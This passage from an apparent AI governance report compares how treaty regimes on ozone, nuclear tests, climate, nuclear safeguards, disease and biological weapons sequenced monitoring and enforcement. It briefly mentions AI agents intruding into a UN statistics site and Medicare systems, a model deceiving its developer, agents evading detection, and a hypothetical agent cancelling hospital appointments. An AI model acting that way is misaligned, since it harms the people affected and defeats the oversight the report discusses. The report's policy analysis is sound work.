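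Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. British governments had paid for measurements there since the 1950s as general science, with no treaty in mind. An American satellite had recorded the low values too, but NASA's software had marked them as suspect.

The ozone hole alarmed the public and helped the negotiators who wanted limits. But when states signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, and the aircraft that collected the decisive evidence were still flying over Antarctica. Commercial interests also helped. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and American manufacturers wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules. DuPont, the largest producer, came to accept international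 limits in 1986 and had the means to develop substitutes.

The link between measurement and control is clearer after 1987. The Montreal Protocol, signed that year, required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Once scientists had established the cause of the ozone hole, governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. They could move quickly because the protocol lets a qualified majority tighten the timetable for chemicals it already covers, and its decision binds every member without new ratification.

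The ozone regime is a poor precedent for postponing enforcement, however. The Montreal Protocol came only 30 months after the Vienna Convention and contained trade restrictions from the start. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect in 1989. Later bans covered exports to non-members and products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could be exempted from these bans if it showed that it kept to the limits anyway. The restrictions made it less profitable to stay out of the protocol and kept companies from moving their factories to non-member countries to avoid the rules.

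In 1990 members adopted a provisional procedure for dealing with breaches, and they made it permanent in 1992. They can offer a state help, caution it, or suspend its privileges under the protocol, including trade. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the others restricted its exports of the chemicals, and the World Bank and rich countries paid to close the factories that made them. A separate fund supports developing countries. In November 2026 members set its budget for the next three years at $695 million, including $335 million left unspent from earlier periods, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

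### The CFC-11 violation

The best evidence for the value of independent monitoring is a violation that nobody reported. Governments' reports indicated that CFC production had ended by the start of 2010, as the protocol required. But NOAA (2021), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, explains that by 2013 the concentration of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, was falling more slowly when it should have been falling faster. Its scientists announced in 2018 that someone was probably making CFC-11 again. NOAA has called this the first known substantive violation of the protocol.

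Two separate networks, one run by NOAA and the other partly funded by NASA, had measured the change. Researchers then used data from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the extra emissions to eastern China. The Ozone Secretariat says they could not trace the rest because too few stations covered other parts of the world.

The members of the Montreal Protocol reminded one another of their duty to report and asked their scientific panels for more information, but nobody fined China. The Chinese government sent inspectors to all 16 factories that made carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, and installed equipment to monitor production in real time, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2021). The government also proposed heavier fines.

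Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, found that emissions fell by about 26 per cent in one year, to 52,000 tonnes. That was close to the average for 2008 to 2012, before emissions rose. They think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall.

The dates don't fit neatly into a sequence of detection, embarrassment and correction. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* places the fall in eastern Chinese production in 2017 and 2018, so part of it may have come before the announcement. Chinese inspectors also found much less illegal production than the air samples implied. The announcement came about five years after the slowdown became visible, a delay that would be far too long for dealing with an uncontrolled AI agent in a hospital.

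The ban also had to exist before the measurements could expose a violation. In 1985 the same rise in CFC-11 would have been legal, and scientists could only have recorded it. The members had a rule, the Chinese government had the power to enforce it at home, and data from the two networks alerted everyone to the problem. An AI incident office that opened before any rules existed would supply only the alerts.

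The members have supported the monitoring much less generously than the fund. The World Meteorological Organization has warned that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At the November meeting, governments discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, because observed emissions do not match what states report. They encouraged states to share estimates based on observation, but only voluntarily.

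### The nuclear test ban

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they thought seismologists could not reliably distinguish a distant explosion from an earthquake. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work on the problem. In *The GSE Story*, Console describes Swedish papers from that spring that proposed international cooperation to monitor a complete ban.

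The conference did not begin negotiating such a ban until January 1994. Meanwhile, governments lent the group their own scientists and seismic stations. By 1984, according to their report to the Committee on Disarmament, the experts had drafted an operating manual for international data centres and instructions for a trial of the whole system. They held that trial the same year and two more in the 1990s.

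This preparation made the treaty easier to write. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, described seismic monitoring as the most developed of the four technologies that the treaty would use, and gave the group much of the credit. He was assessing his own group's work, but the other three technologies (for detecting radioactive particles and gases, low-frequency sound in the air, and sound under water) had not had twenty years of joint planning. The group also supplied people to the treaty's preparatory commission. Ringdal served the group throughout its existence and then worked on verification for the commission from 1997 to 2016, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian institute he once directed. Supporters of monitoring first expect an AI incident office to train future inspectors in much the same way.

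But the group's work did not bring about the ban, because the obstacle was political. By the late 1960s seismologists could already do what negotiators had wanted in 1963, yet states conducted more than 1,500 underground tests in the thirty years after the 1963 treaty. Serious negotiations became possible only after the Cold War, when four of the five recognised nuclear powers had already stopped testing.

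The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) notes that the treaty still has not entered into force, because it needs ratification by 44 named states. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An organisation in Vienna nevertheless runs the treaty's monitoring network with money from the signatories, and has built about nine tenths of the 337 planned stations and laboratories. In July 2026 it repaired the last faulty part of the network's underwater system, giving that system full coverage for the first time, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

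The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea conducted between 2006 and 2017. The first had a yield of less than a kiloton, but more than twenty seismic stations picked it up, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada found traces of radioactive xenon. In 2013, member states received the first estimate of the test's time and place little more than an hour after it happened, before North Korea announced it. This warning system is far better than any that exists for AI.

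The monitoring network has been much weaker at stopping tests than at detecting them. North Korea never signed the treaty, and nobody can demand an inspection under the treaty until it enters into force. The consequences came from the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions five days after the first test, but North Korea tested five more times. It has not tested since 2017, but detection can hardly be the reason, since it knew from the start that the network would detect the explosions.

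The network is also less reliable at identifying very small explosions. IPPNW, an international association of doctors against nuclear weapons, considers all signatories compliant, but American officials have accused Russia of conducting tests too small for the network to identify with confidence. On-site inspections might settle such a dispute, so here the missing treaty powers weaken the monitoring itself.

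The network also depends on states continuing to pay for it. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that funding problems now threaten it. The network has lasted thirty years without a treaty in force, which suggests that monitoring need not collapse without enforcement, but also that enforcement powers may not follow within a few years.

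### Climate change

Charles Keeling, an American chemist, began continuous measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, mostly with American public money. Within a few years the record showed a steady rise. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN body that assesses climate research, published its first report. Two years later states adopted a framework convention on climate change, under which industrial countries would report their emissions and aim to return them to 1990 levels. In this case the measurements and the scientific assessment plainly helped bring about the treaty.

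The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets for industrial countries, which applied from 2008 to 2012. Its compliance system was unusually strong. If a country exceeded its limit, an enforcement branch could make it deduct the excess plus 30 per cent from its next allowance. The branch could also demand a plan for returning to compliance and bar the country from selling emission allowances.

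The branch dealt effectively with countries that kept poor records. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because the Greek system for estimating emissions was inadequate. Greece improved the system and regained its trading rights later that year. The penalty was easy to apply, and Greece could end it by hiring competent staff.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below 1990 levels, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above. In December 2011 the government announced that it would leave the protocol, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the end of the target period. Ministers said that staying in would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The enforcement branch could do nothing, because the 30 per cent penalty would have applied to a later period that Canada was free not to join.

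The penalty alone does not explain Canada's withdrawal. Most of the cost of staying came from the target itself, which Canada would have had to buy allowances to meet. The United States, Canada's main competitor and customer, had never ratified the protocol and faced no target. Still, a penalty that a country can avoid by leaving is weak. The ozone regime's trade restrictions gave countries a reason to stay, because they would have applied to any country that left.

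Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, states went back to reporting and persuasion. Each government sets its own target and reports on its progress every two years, and experts review the reports. A committee helps states that fall behind but may not punish them. *Lessons from the Paris Agreement for International Pandemic Law and Beyond* places Paris in a new generation of environmental treaties that drop the enforcement elements of Kyoto and Montreal, and recommends the Paris approach for other fields. It argues that problems shared by many countries need continuous review and practical help more than judgments about past breaches.

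The Paris Agreement attracted nearly every state, including large emitters that had no targets under Kyoto. But the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, even though the agreement had no penalties. A soft agreement on AI might not keep the United States in either, and many of the leading developers are based there. Governments have also been unwilling to accept strong limits on carbon dioxide despite nearly seventy years of excellent measurement, because almost everyone used fossil fuels and the alternatives were expensive until recently.

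### Signals, substitutes and producers

Three conditions help explain why the four regimes' results differ so much: whether outsiders could measure and trace a physical signal, whether affordable substitutes existed, and how many producers had to change. The quality of the science cannot explain the differences, because all four regimes had good science.

| Regime | Signal available to outsiders | Substitutes when limits came | Who had to change | Result |
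|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain | Sulphur in air and rain, traceable with models | Smoke-cleaning equipment, gas and nuclear power | Power stations and smelters in many countries | Binding cuts, mostly kept |
| Ozone | CFCs in the air, partly traceable | Available within a few years | A small number of chemical companies | Production almost ended |
| Nuclear tests | Shock waves and radioactive gas, traceable | Computer simulation, for experienced nuclear powers | Fewer than ten states | Tests nearly ended, treaty not in force |
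| Climate | Carbon dioxide in the air, hard to trace to one country | Expensive in the 1990s | Almost everyone | Binding targets for some, then voluntary ones |

Four cases are too few to prove that these conditions are decisive. Kakebeeke's longer list for air pollution includes scientific consensus, accepted leadership, and a clear advantage of international over national action. Still, ozone had the most favourable combination of conditions and the strongest result, and climate had the least favourable combination.

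AI only partly meets the first condition. Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct what an agent did on their own computers, as with the UN statistics site. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a very large data centre, but not what its computers are doing. A monitoring station abroad could not detect a model deceiving its developer inside a laboratory. According to Bengio, AI agents have also tried to evade detection, whereas measuring sulphur does not change how it drifts.

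Some dangerous practices have substitutes. A company can test an agent on a sealed copy of the internet instead of the real one, though this takes longer and is less realistic. It can also give agents fewer permissions and check their outside activity daily. The most capable models have no comparable substitute, because customers and governments want them for the same abilities that make them dangerous. A rule about testing therefore resembles the limits on CFCs, while a cap on training is more like a limit on fossil fuels, which are harder to replace.

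AI most resembles the ozone case in having few leading producers, and some of their executives, like DuPont's in 1986, say they would accept common rules. But this advantage may not last. Europe took eight years to get from the start of EMEP to the first sulphur protocol. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it would fall by a factor of more than 6,500 over the same length of time, and many more organisations could then train a model as capable as today's best.

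A framework convention on AI would therefore need a much faster second stage than the air pollution convention had. The Montreal Protocol has two provisions worth copying. States could let a qualified majority lower a threshold for computing power as training becomes more efficient, without waiting for every parliament to ratify the change. They could also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that do not join, and exempt any of them that shows it follows the rules. Both provisions would require the United States and China to accept binding rules from the start, which neither has offered to do.

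## International regimes in which controls came first or monitoring stood alone

People who want a global body for AI often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Sam Altman said in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needed something like it, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. The IAEA's statute, in force since 1957, provided for both inspectors and reporting offenders to the UN Security Council, so its founders did not build monitoring first. No worldwide treaty obliged states to warn one another of a reactor accident until 1986.

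Two other regimes have developed little beyond either monitoring or controls. The International Health Regulations require governments to report dangerous outbreaks, but nobody can penalise a government that fails to do so. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors.

### Inspectors from the start

The IAEA grew out of a bargain that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. Countries without nuclear technology would get help with reactors, fuel and training in return for promising not to use any of it for weapons. Inspectors would compare each state's accounts of its nuclear material with what they found on site, a system of checks called safeguards.

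The IAEA statute covers detection, judgement and penalties in a single article. Inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material. They report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a committee of member states. The Board must tell the offending state to correct the breach, and must report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the Board can cut off its nuclear assistance and ask for equipment and material back. The members can also suspend the state.

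These penalties hurt only a state that still needs the help. Belfield's chip restrictions rely on similar leverage and would weaken as more countries learned to make advanced chips.

At first the IAEA's inspectors had little to inspect. Their powers covered only the agency's own projects and whatever else states chose to submit, and they made their first visits in the early 1960s, to a few small reactors. After the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, members other than the five recognised nuclear powers had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. But the governments about to be inspected helped negotiate the standard agreement, which limited routine visits to agreed points at sites the state itself had declared. By the time most of the world accepted inspections, inspectors had much less access than the IAEA's statute had provided for.

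A proposal in Just Security would create an AI agency last. It would start with a rapid response network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, whose members would have to exchange data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours. Governments would also sign agreements requiring their regulators to respond to one another's notices. The proposal favors this order partly because AI cannot wait for a decade of ratifications, which it says the IAEA needed. In fact, the IAEA's statute needed only 18 ratifications and took effect in July 1957, after opening for signature in October 1956. Persuading most states to accept inspections of everything they had declared took until the 1970s.

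### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad. They found the declared material where it should have been. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered that Iraq had been trying for years to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited.

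The earlier inspectors had correctly verified what Iraq declared, but they had not checked whether it had declared everything. The IAEA could have requested a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never done so and would have needed some reason to suspect that one existed. An AI inspectorate that visited only registered data centres could likewise approve them all while a developer trained a forbidden model in an unregistered one.

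In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol to fill this gap. States that accept it must declare much more, including factories that make parts for enrichment plants and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already at the site. They can also take dust samples, which a laboratory can test for traces of secret enrichment.

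The protocol came forty years after the statute. Supporters of monitoring first can fairly point out that the people who wrote the original safeguards had seen little cheating, and that a determined cheat could evade them. But the IAEA took only six years to write better ones because it already had inspectors, a budget and agreements with most of the world. Governments starting from nothing in 1991 would probably have needed much longer. The gap is still partly open because each state decides whether to accept the protocol. More than 140 have brought it into force. Iran signed it in 2003 but has never ratified it.

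### Referral to the Security Council

According to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, there had been six cases of non-compliance with safeguards by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had disclosed their own past violations, and the Board reported them to the Security Council for information only. This treatment resembled a safe harbour, although nobody had promised it to them in advance.

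In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's Board of Governors reported the refusal to the UN Security Council, which only urged North Korea to reconsider. In June 1994 the Board stopped most technical aid to North Korea, which left the IAEA three days later. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

With Iran, each step took months or years. An exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The Board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Resolutions adopted between 2006 and 2010 also required Iran to suspend enrichment and ratify the Additional Protocol, but Iran ignored most of the provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Iran later accepted strict limits in a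 2015 deal in exchange for sanctions relief, so the pressure probably had some effect. The United States left that deal in 2018.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, but its resolution put off the report to the Security Council that the statute requires (UK government, 2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed (The Express Tribune, 2026). The Board did not vote to send the report until September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding. The vote was 23 to three with eight abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against (Al-Monitor, 2026). By then Iran was again at war with the United States and Israel, and Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported the argument that inspections were impossible during the fighting. UN sanctions had already returned in September 2025, through a separate procedure in the 2015 deal that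 Russia and China refuse to recognise.

A treaty can require referral and still leave governments to decide when it happens. An AI agency with the same procedure would face more difficulty, because the United States and China could veto any action against their own developers.

### Accident notification after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear power station noticed the radioactivity, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and a second convention on emergency assistance. The drafters could work from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which supports Chatham House's advice to have a text ready before the crisis.

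The notification convention took effect in October 1986 because it needed the consent of only three states. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations. The convention's text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), could serve as a first draft for AI with few changes. After a serious accident, the state responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every state that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must promptly follow with details of the cause, the release, the weather and any protective measures, and send updates as the emergency develops. Every member names a contact point that is available at all times, and the IAEA keeps the list and passes notices on. If a similar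 list had existed for AI, OpenAI's Medicare warning might not have gone to a public inbox.

However, the duty applies only if radioactive material crosses or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. Reporting near misses and purely domestic accidents is voluntary. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty, and a member can opt out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice when it joins.

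In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. The Russian government denied that the plant was the source, and no state ever admitted to the release. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so there may have been no duty to report the release. There may likewise have been no duty to report in the case of OpenAI's agents and the UN statistics site.

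Rules on reactor safety came later still. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, each member reports on its nuclear power stations every three years and answers questions from the others at a meeting in Vienna. This peer review involves no inspectors and no penalties. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding duty to upgrade older plants, but in 2015 governments adopted only a non-binding declaration.

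An "IAEA for AI" could therefore mean two different things. For weapons, the IAEA has inspectors and a route to sanctions. For accidents, it runs a notification system and hosts peer reviews, while each state regulates its own reactors. The breaches of 2026 were accidents, so the accident model would have been the relevant one. A secret training run above an agreed limit would call for the weapons model.

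### How the health regulations raise an alarm

The International Health Regulations are the closest existing equivalent to a global, real-time incident system. States adopted the current version in 2005, after the Chinese government had been slow to disclose the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. The earlier rules did not require China to report the outbreak, because by then they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The current rules cover any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever its cause, and 197 states are now parties.

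An alarm goes through five steps.

1. Local health workers notice unusual illness or deaths and report them. National officials must be able to assess every urgent report within 48 hours.
2. Officials check a short list. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or a new type of human influenza always requires notification.
3. For anything else, they ask four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? Two yeses make notification compulsory.
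4. The government notifies the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment, through an office that answers at all times.
5. The WHO's Director-General decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting the affected state and a committee of experts, and recommends what countries should do. The recommendations are not binding.

If everyone meets their deadlines, the WHO learns of an urgent event within 72 hours of national officials receiving the report. The local stage before that has no fixed time limit.

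The WHO can also act on unofficial reports from doctors, journalists or other governments. It has to ask the state concerned to confirm them, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses to cooperate and the risk is great enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries. The government of the country where the outbreak began cannot veto the declaration of an emergency. An AI office with these rules could have taken Rowan Howard-Jones's evidence about the UN statistics site, demanded a reply from OpenAI within 24 hours and warned others if none came.

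But the WHO can't fine a government that says nothing, and it can't send investigators without an invitation. States go to arbitration only if they agree to.

### Ebola and Covid-19

In the West African Ebola epidemic, most of the delay came before and after the first notice to the WHO. The first known patient, a small child in Guinea, died in December 2013. Guinea lacked the laboratories and trained staff to identify the disease quickly, and the government reported the outbreak only in March 2014. The International Health Regulations had required every state to build this capacity by 2012, but in 2014 only about a third said they had done so.

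The WHO then waited until 8 August to declare an emergency, although the charity Médecins Sans Frontières had said in June that the epidemic was out of control. More than 900 people had died by August, and the final toll was over 11,000. WHO officials had been notified of the outbreak but were reluctant to act. In emails from June that journalists later obtained, they worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies.

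Nearly a quarter of the WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not recommended, according to the panel that reviewed its response. Airlines cancelled flights, which made it harder to bring in doctors and supplies. The regulations let a state go beyond the WHO's advice if it has scientific grounds and explains them within 48 hours of acting. Many governments gave no explanation, and the WHO could only ask them to reconsider.

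The WHO learned of Covid-19 sooner than it had learned of SARS, which China reported about three months after the first cases. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China picked up a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January, received a somewhat late reply on 3 January, and alerted all members on 5 January. But Chinese laboratories had the new virus's genome for more than a week before anyone published it, and officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading from person to person.

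The WHO Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, when there were 98 known cases outside China, and advised against restricting travel and trade. Many governments did little for weeks except restrict travel, and by the end of March most had closed their borders to at least some foreigners. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* calls the response "chaos". Some of the restrictions were probably sensible, since Australia and New Zealand kept deaths low for two years with their borders closed. The WHO's advice was wrong for them, and penalties for ignoring it could have led to more deaths.

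The restrictions also discourage reporting. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant. Within days dozens of governments had banned flights from southern Africa, and South African ministers complained that other countries were punishing theirs for its honesty. In the earlier formula for when a company reports, the bans raised C, the cost of disclosure. A safe harbour from the WHO would not have lowered C, because the bans came from panicking foreign governments. A company that reported a rogue agent might similarly lose all its customers the same day.

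Neither epidemic shows that penalties would have produced earlier warnings. Guinea needed laboratories, and hardly any government would have tried to fine China. Compensating countries for trade they lose by reporting an outbreak might have done more, but the regulations don't provide for this.

### The 2024 amendments

The WHO's members tried to fix some of this with amendments adopted in June 2024. According to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), these took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. They create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, threatens to overwhelm health systems and seriously disrupts societies, or is likely to do so. Each state must name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. A new financial mechanism is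 supposed to help poorer countries find money for surveillance and response, but it has no fund of its own.

Governments rejected an "early action alert", a lower level of alarm for events that were worrying but not yet emergencies. That seems a mistake, since the Director-General hesitated over Ebola partly because the only available alarm was a declaration of emergency. Gomez and colleagues avoid this problem for AI by separating an alert from an escalation.

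The amendments also set up a committee of all member states to oversee how countries carry out the regulations. The United States and the EU had wanted it to put more pressure on states that failed to comply, but they accepted a milder version proposed by African governments, under which the committee must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way. The American government, under a new president, still rejected the whole package in 2025, as did Argentina, Israel and Italy. Seven other states also rejected it, mostly because their parliaments had to approve it first. The United States objected that the amendments threatened national sovereignty, although, like the Paris Agreement, they contain no penalties.

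### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but no country can join it until members finish an annex on how countries share dangerous pathogens and who gets the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that negotiators needed more time, and PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas, records that the World Health Assembly extended the talks that month. The target is now the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

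The dispute is over what countries should get in return for sharing pathogen samples and data. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that African governments insist that access to pathogens and a share in the benefits are inseparable. Under their proposal, countries or regions would keep the samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract before using them. Pakistan's delegate said that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back". Countries have some reason to insist on a return. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO after learning that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians were unlikely to be able to afford.

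This counts against the premise that states accept information-sharing sooner than coercion. They have spent more than a year negotiating this annex, and the sharing itself is the obstacle. An AI warning service should be easier to negotiate, because incident reports are less valuable than virus samples and most of the information would flow from rich countries to poor ones. But developing countries would also supply logs from their hospitals and ministries, which would help foreign companies improve their products. They might reasonably ask for response teams or cheaper access to safe models in return.

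### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1972 states agreed never to make, store or acquire biological weapons. The convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. Only Russia has formally complained. In 2022 it made accusations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate.

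The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three sponsors. Soon after signing, its leaders greatly expanded their biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that pretended to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials voiced their suspicions the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

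Members of the Biological Weapons Convention introduced voluntary monitoring in 1986, when they agreed to exchange information each year on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. In most years since, fewer than half have submitted a report, and nobody checks the reports. The Soviet government took part while running a secret biological weapons programme.

From 1995, diplomats negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspicious sites. The American government rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials thought inspectors would probably miss a hidden weapons programme and might well take secrets from drug companies and the country's own biodefence laboratories.

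The objection was serious, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a competent team can clean it before an inspector arrives. The chips that train AI models can likewise be put to harmless or harmful uses, though a frontier data centre is much harder to hide than a laboratory. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system would still need data from inside laboratories, which the members have never agreed to provide.

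The Biological Weapons Convention is a warning, especially for the red-lines campaign. The leading powers agreed early to a clear prohibition, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from cheating, and in more than fifty years states have failed to add a way to verify compliance. The prohibition may have restrained other states. Few governments are thought to have had biological weapons programmes since, and none openly claims one, but this may also be because the weapons are unpredictable and have limited military use.

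### Eight regimes compared

The table gives the years of the first monitoring of the problem by states or scientists, the first binding limit and the first consequence for a breach. For treaties it uses the year of signature or adoption, except for the IAEA statute, where it uses 1957, the year the statute took effect.

| Regime | First monitoring | First binding limit | Years from monitoring to limit | First consequence for a breach | Years from limit to consequence |
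|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain | 1977 | 1985 | 8 | None beyond review by a committee | – |
| Ozone | 1950s | 1987 | About 30 | 1995, limits on Russian exports | 8 |
| Nuclear tests | 1976 | 1996, not in force | 20 | 2006, UN sanctions on North Korea, outside the treaty | 10 |
| Climate | 1958 | 1997 | 39 | 2008, Greece suspended from emissions trading | 11 |
| Nuclear safeguards | Early 1960s | 1957 | Limit came first, by about 5 | 1994, aid to North Korea stopped | 37 |
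| Nuclear accidents | 1986 | 1994, general safety duties | 8 | None | – |
| Infectious disease | 1951 | 1951, limits on quarantine | 0 | None | – |
| Biological weapons | 1986, voluntary returns | 1972 | Limit came first, by 14 | None | – |

Monitoring came first in five of the eight regimes, but that count depends heavily on the starting date chosen for each. The nuclear test row starts with the scientists who prepared for a complete ban. If it started with the partial ban of 1963, the limit would come 13 years before the shared monitoring. The disease row starts with the WHO's first regulations, although European states had agreed in 1893 to notify one another of cholera.

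The eight regimes are not independent either. The IAEA runs two of them, many of the same governments negotiated all of them, and the end of the Cold War helped several advance at about the same time. The final column is just as hard to interpret, because a long wait for the first penalty may mean that nobody dared to punish a breach, that nobody detected one, or that the threat of penalties deterred most breaches.

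The most important caveat is that these cases are not a random sample. They are famous treaties, so the table would omit a monitoring scheme that lost its funding before any treaty followed. Choosing other cases would change the balance. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combined a ban with inspections from the start, and states have destroyed every stockpile they declared under it. Adding it would give a strong example to supporters of introducing monitoring and controls together, but most armies had already decided they could do without chemical weapons, which is not true of frontier AI.

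## Whether incident reports can show that a rule has been broken

An AI incident office would hear about a laboratory only when something had gone wrong there, or nearly had, whereas chemical weapons inspectors visit factories where nothing has gone wrong. Some supporters of monitoring first nevertheless expect such an office to grow into an inspectorate as its staff gain experience and governments learn to trust them. Governments can put off paying for inspections if that is right, but if it is wrong, compliance verification needs its own money and research, and ten years of spending only on incident reports will bring governments no closer to it.

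### A secret training run and a harmful agent

Suppose states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without approval, a figure Belfield describes as the emerging standard for closer scrutiny. Company A secretly trains a model with twice that many and keeps it on its own servers while its engineers study it. The model hurts nobody, so there is no incident to report. Company B trains a much smaller model and follows every rule. One of its agents then gets into a hospital's booking system and cancels 4,000 appointments.

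| | Harm or near miss | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| Run above the limit | Both systems should notice | Only verification can notice (company A) |
| Run within the limit | Only monitoring can notice (company B) | Nothing to find |

Even if an incident office received every report within an hour, it would learn nothing about company A from them. Inspectors would also have no reason to visit company B, even if they had counted every chip in the world.

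Incident reports can show that some rules have been broken. If a rule sets a deadline for reporting, the dates show whether a company missed it. OpenAI's 29-day delay in reporting the Medicare breach, for example, would have broken a 72-hour rule. If a rule forbids companies to let agents under test into other people's computers, a company that reports such a break-in has practically admitted breaking the rule. But a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe usually has to forbid something that happens earlier and harms nobody, such as a very large training run, and incident reports don't help detect that.

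The word "report" adds to the confusion because it also covers routine declarations. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, has called for an international reporting regime for AI developers and the companies that supply their computing power. According to the Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), the regime would reveal attempts to avoid domestic regulation. Belfield similarly wants companies to notify their government before each frontier training run and auditors to receive anonymised records of how heavily the largest data centres use their chips. Companies would send these reports whether or not anything had gone wrong, much as they file tax returns, so the reports are part of verification.

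Someone also has to check what governments declare. Several UN agencies already compile governments' own assessments of epidemic, aviation and nuclear risks. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* warns that these national reports vary in quality and may arrive late or incomplete.

The two systems need different things.

| | Incident monitoring | Compliance verification |
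|---|---|---|
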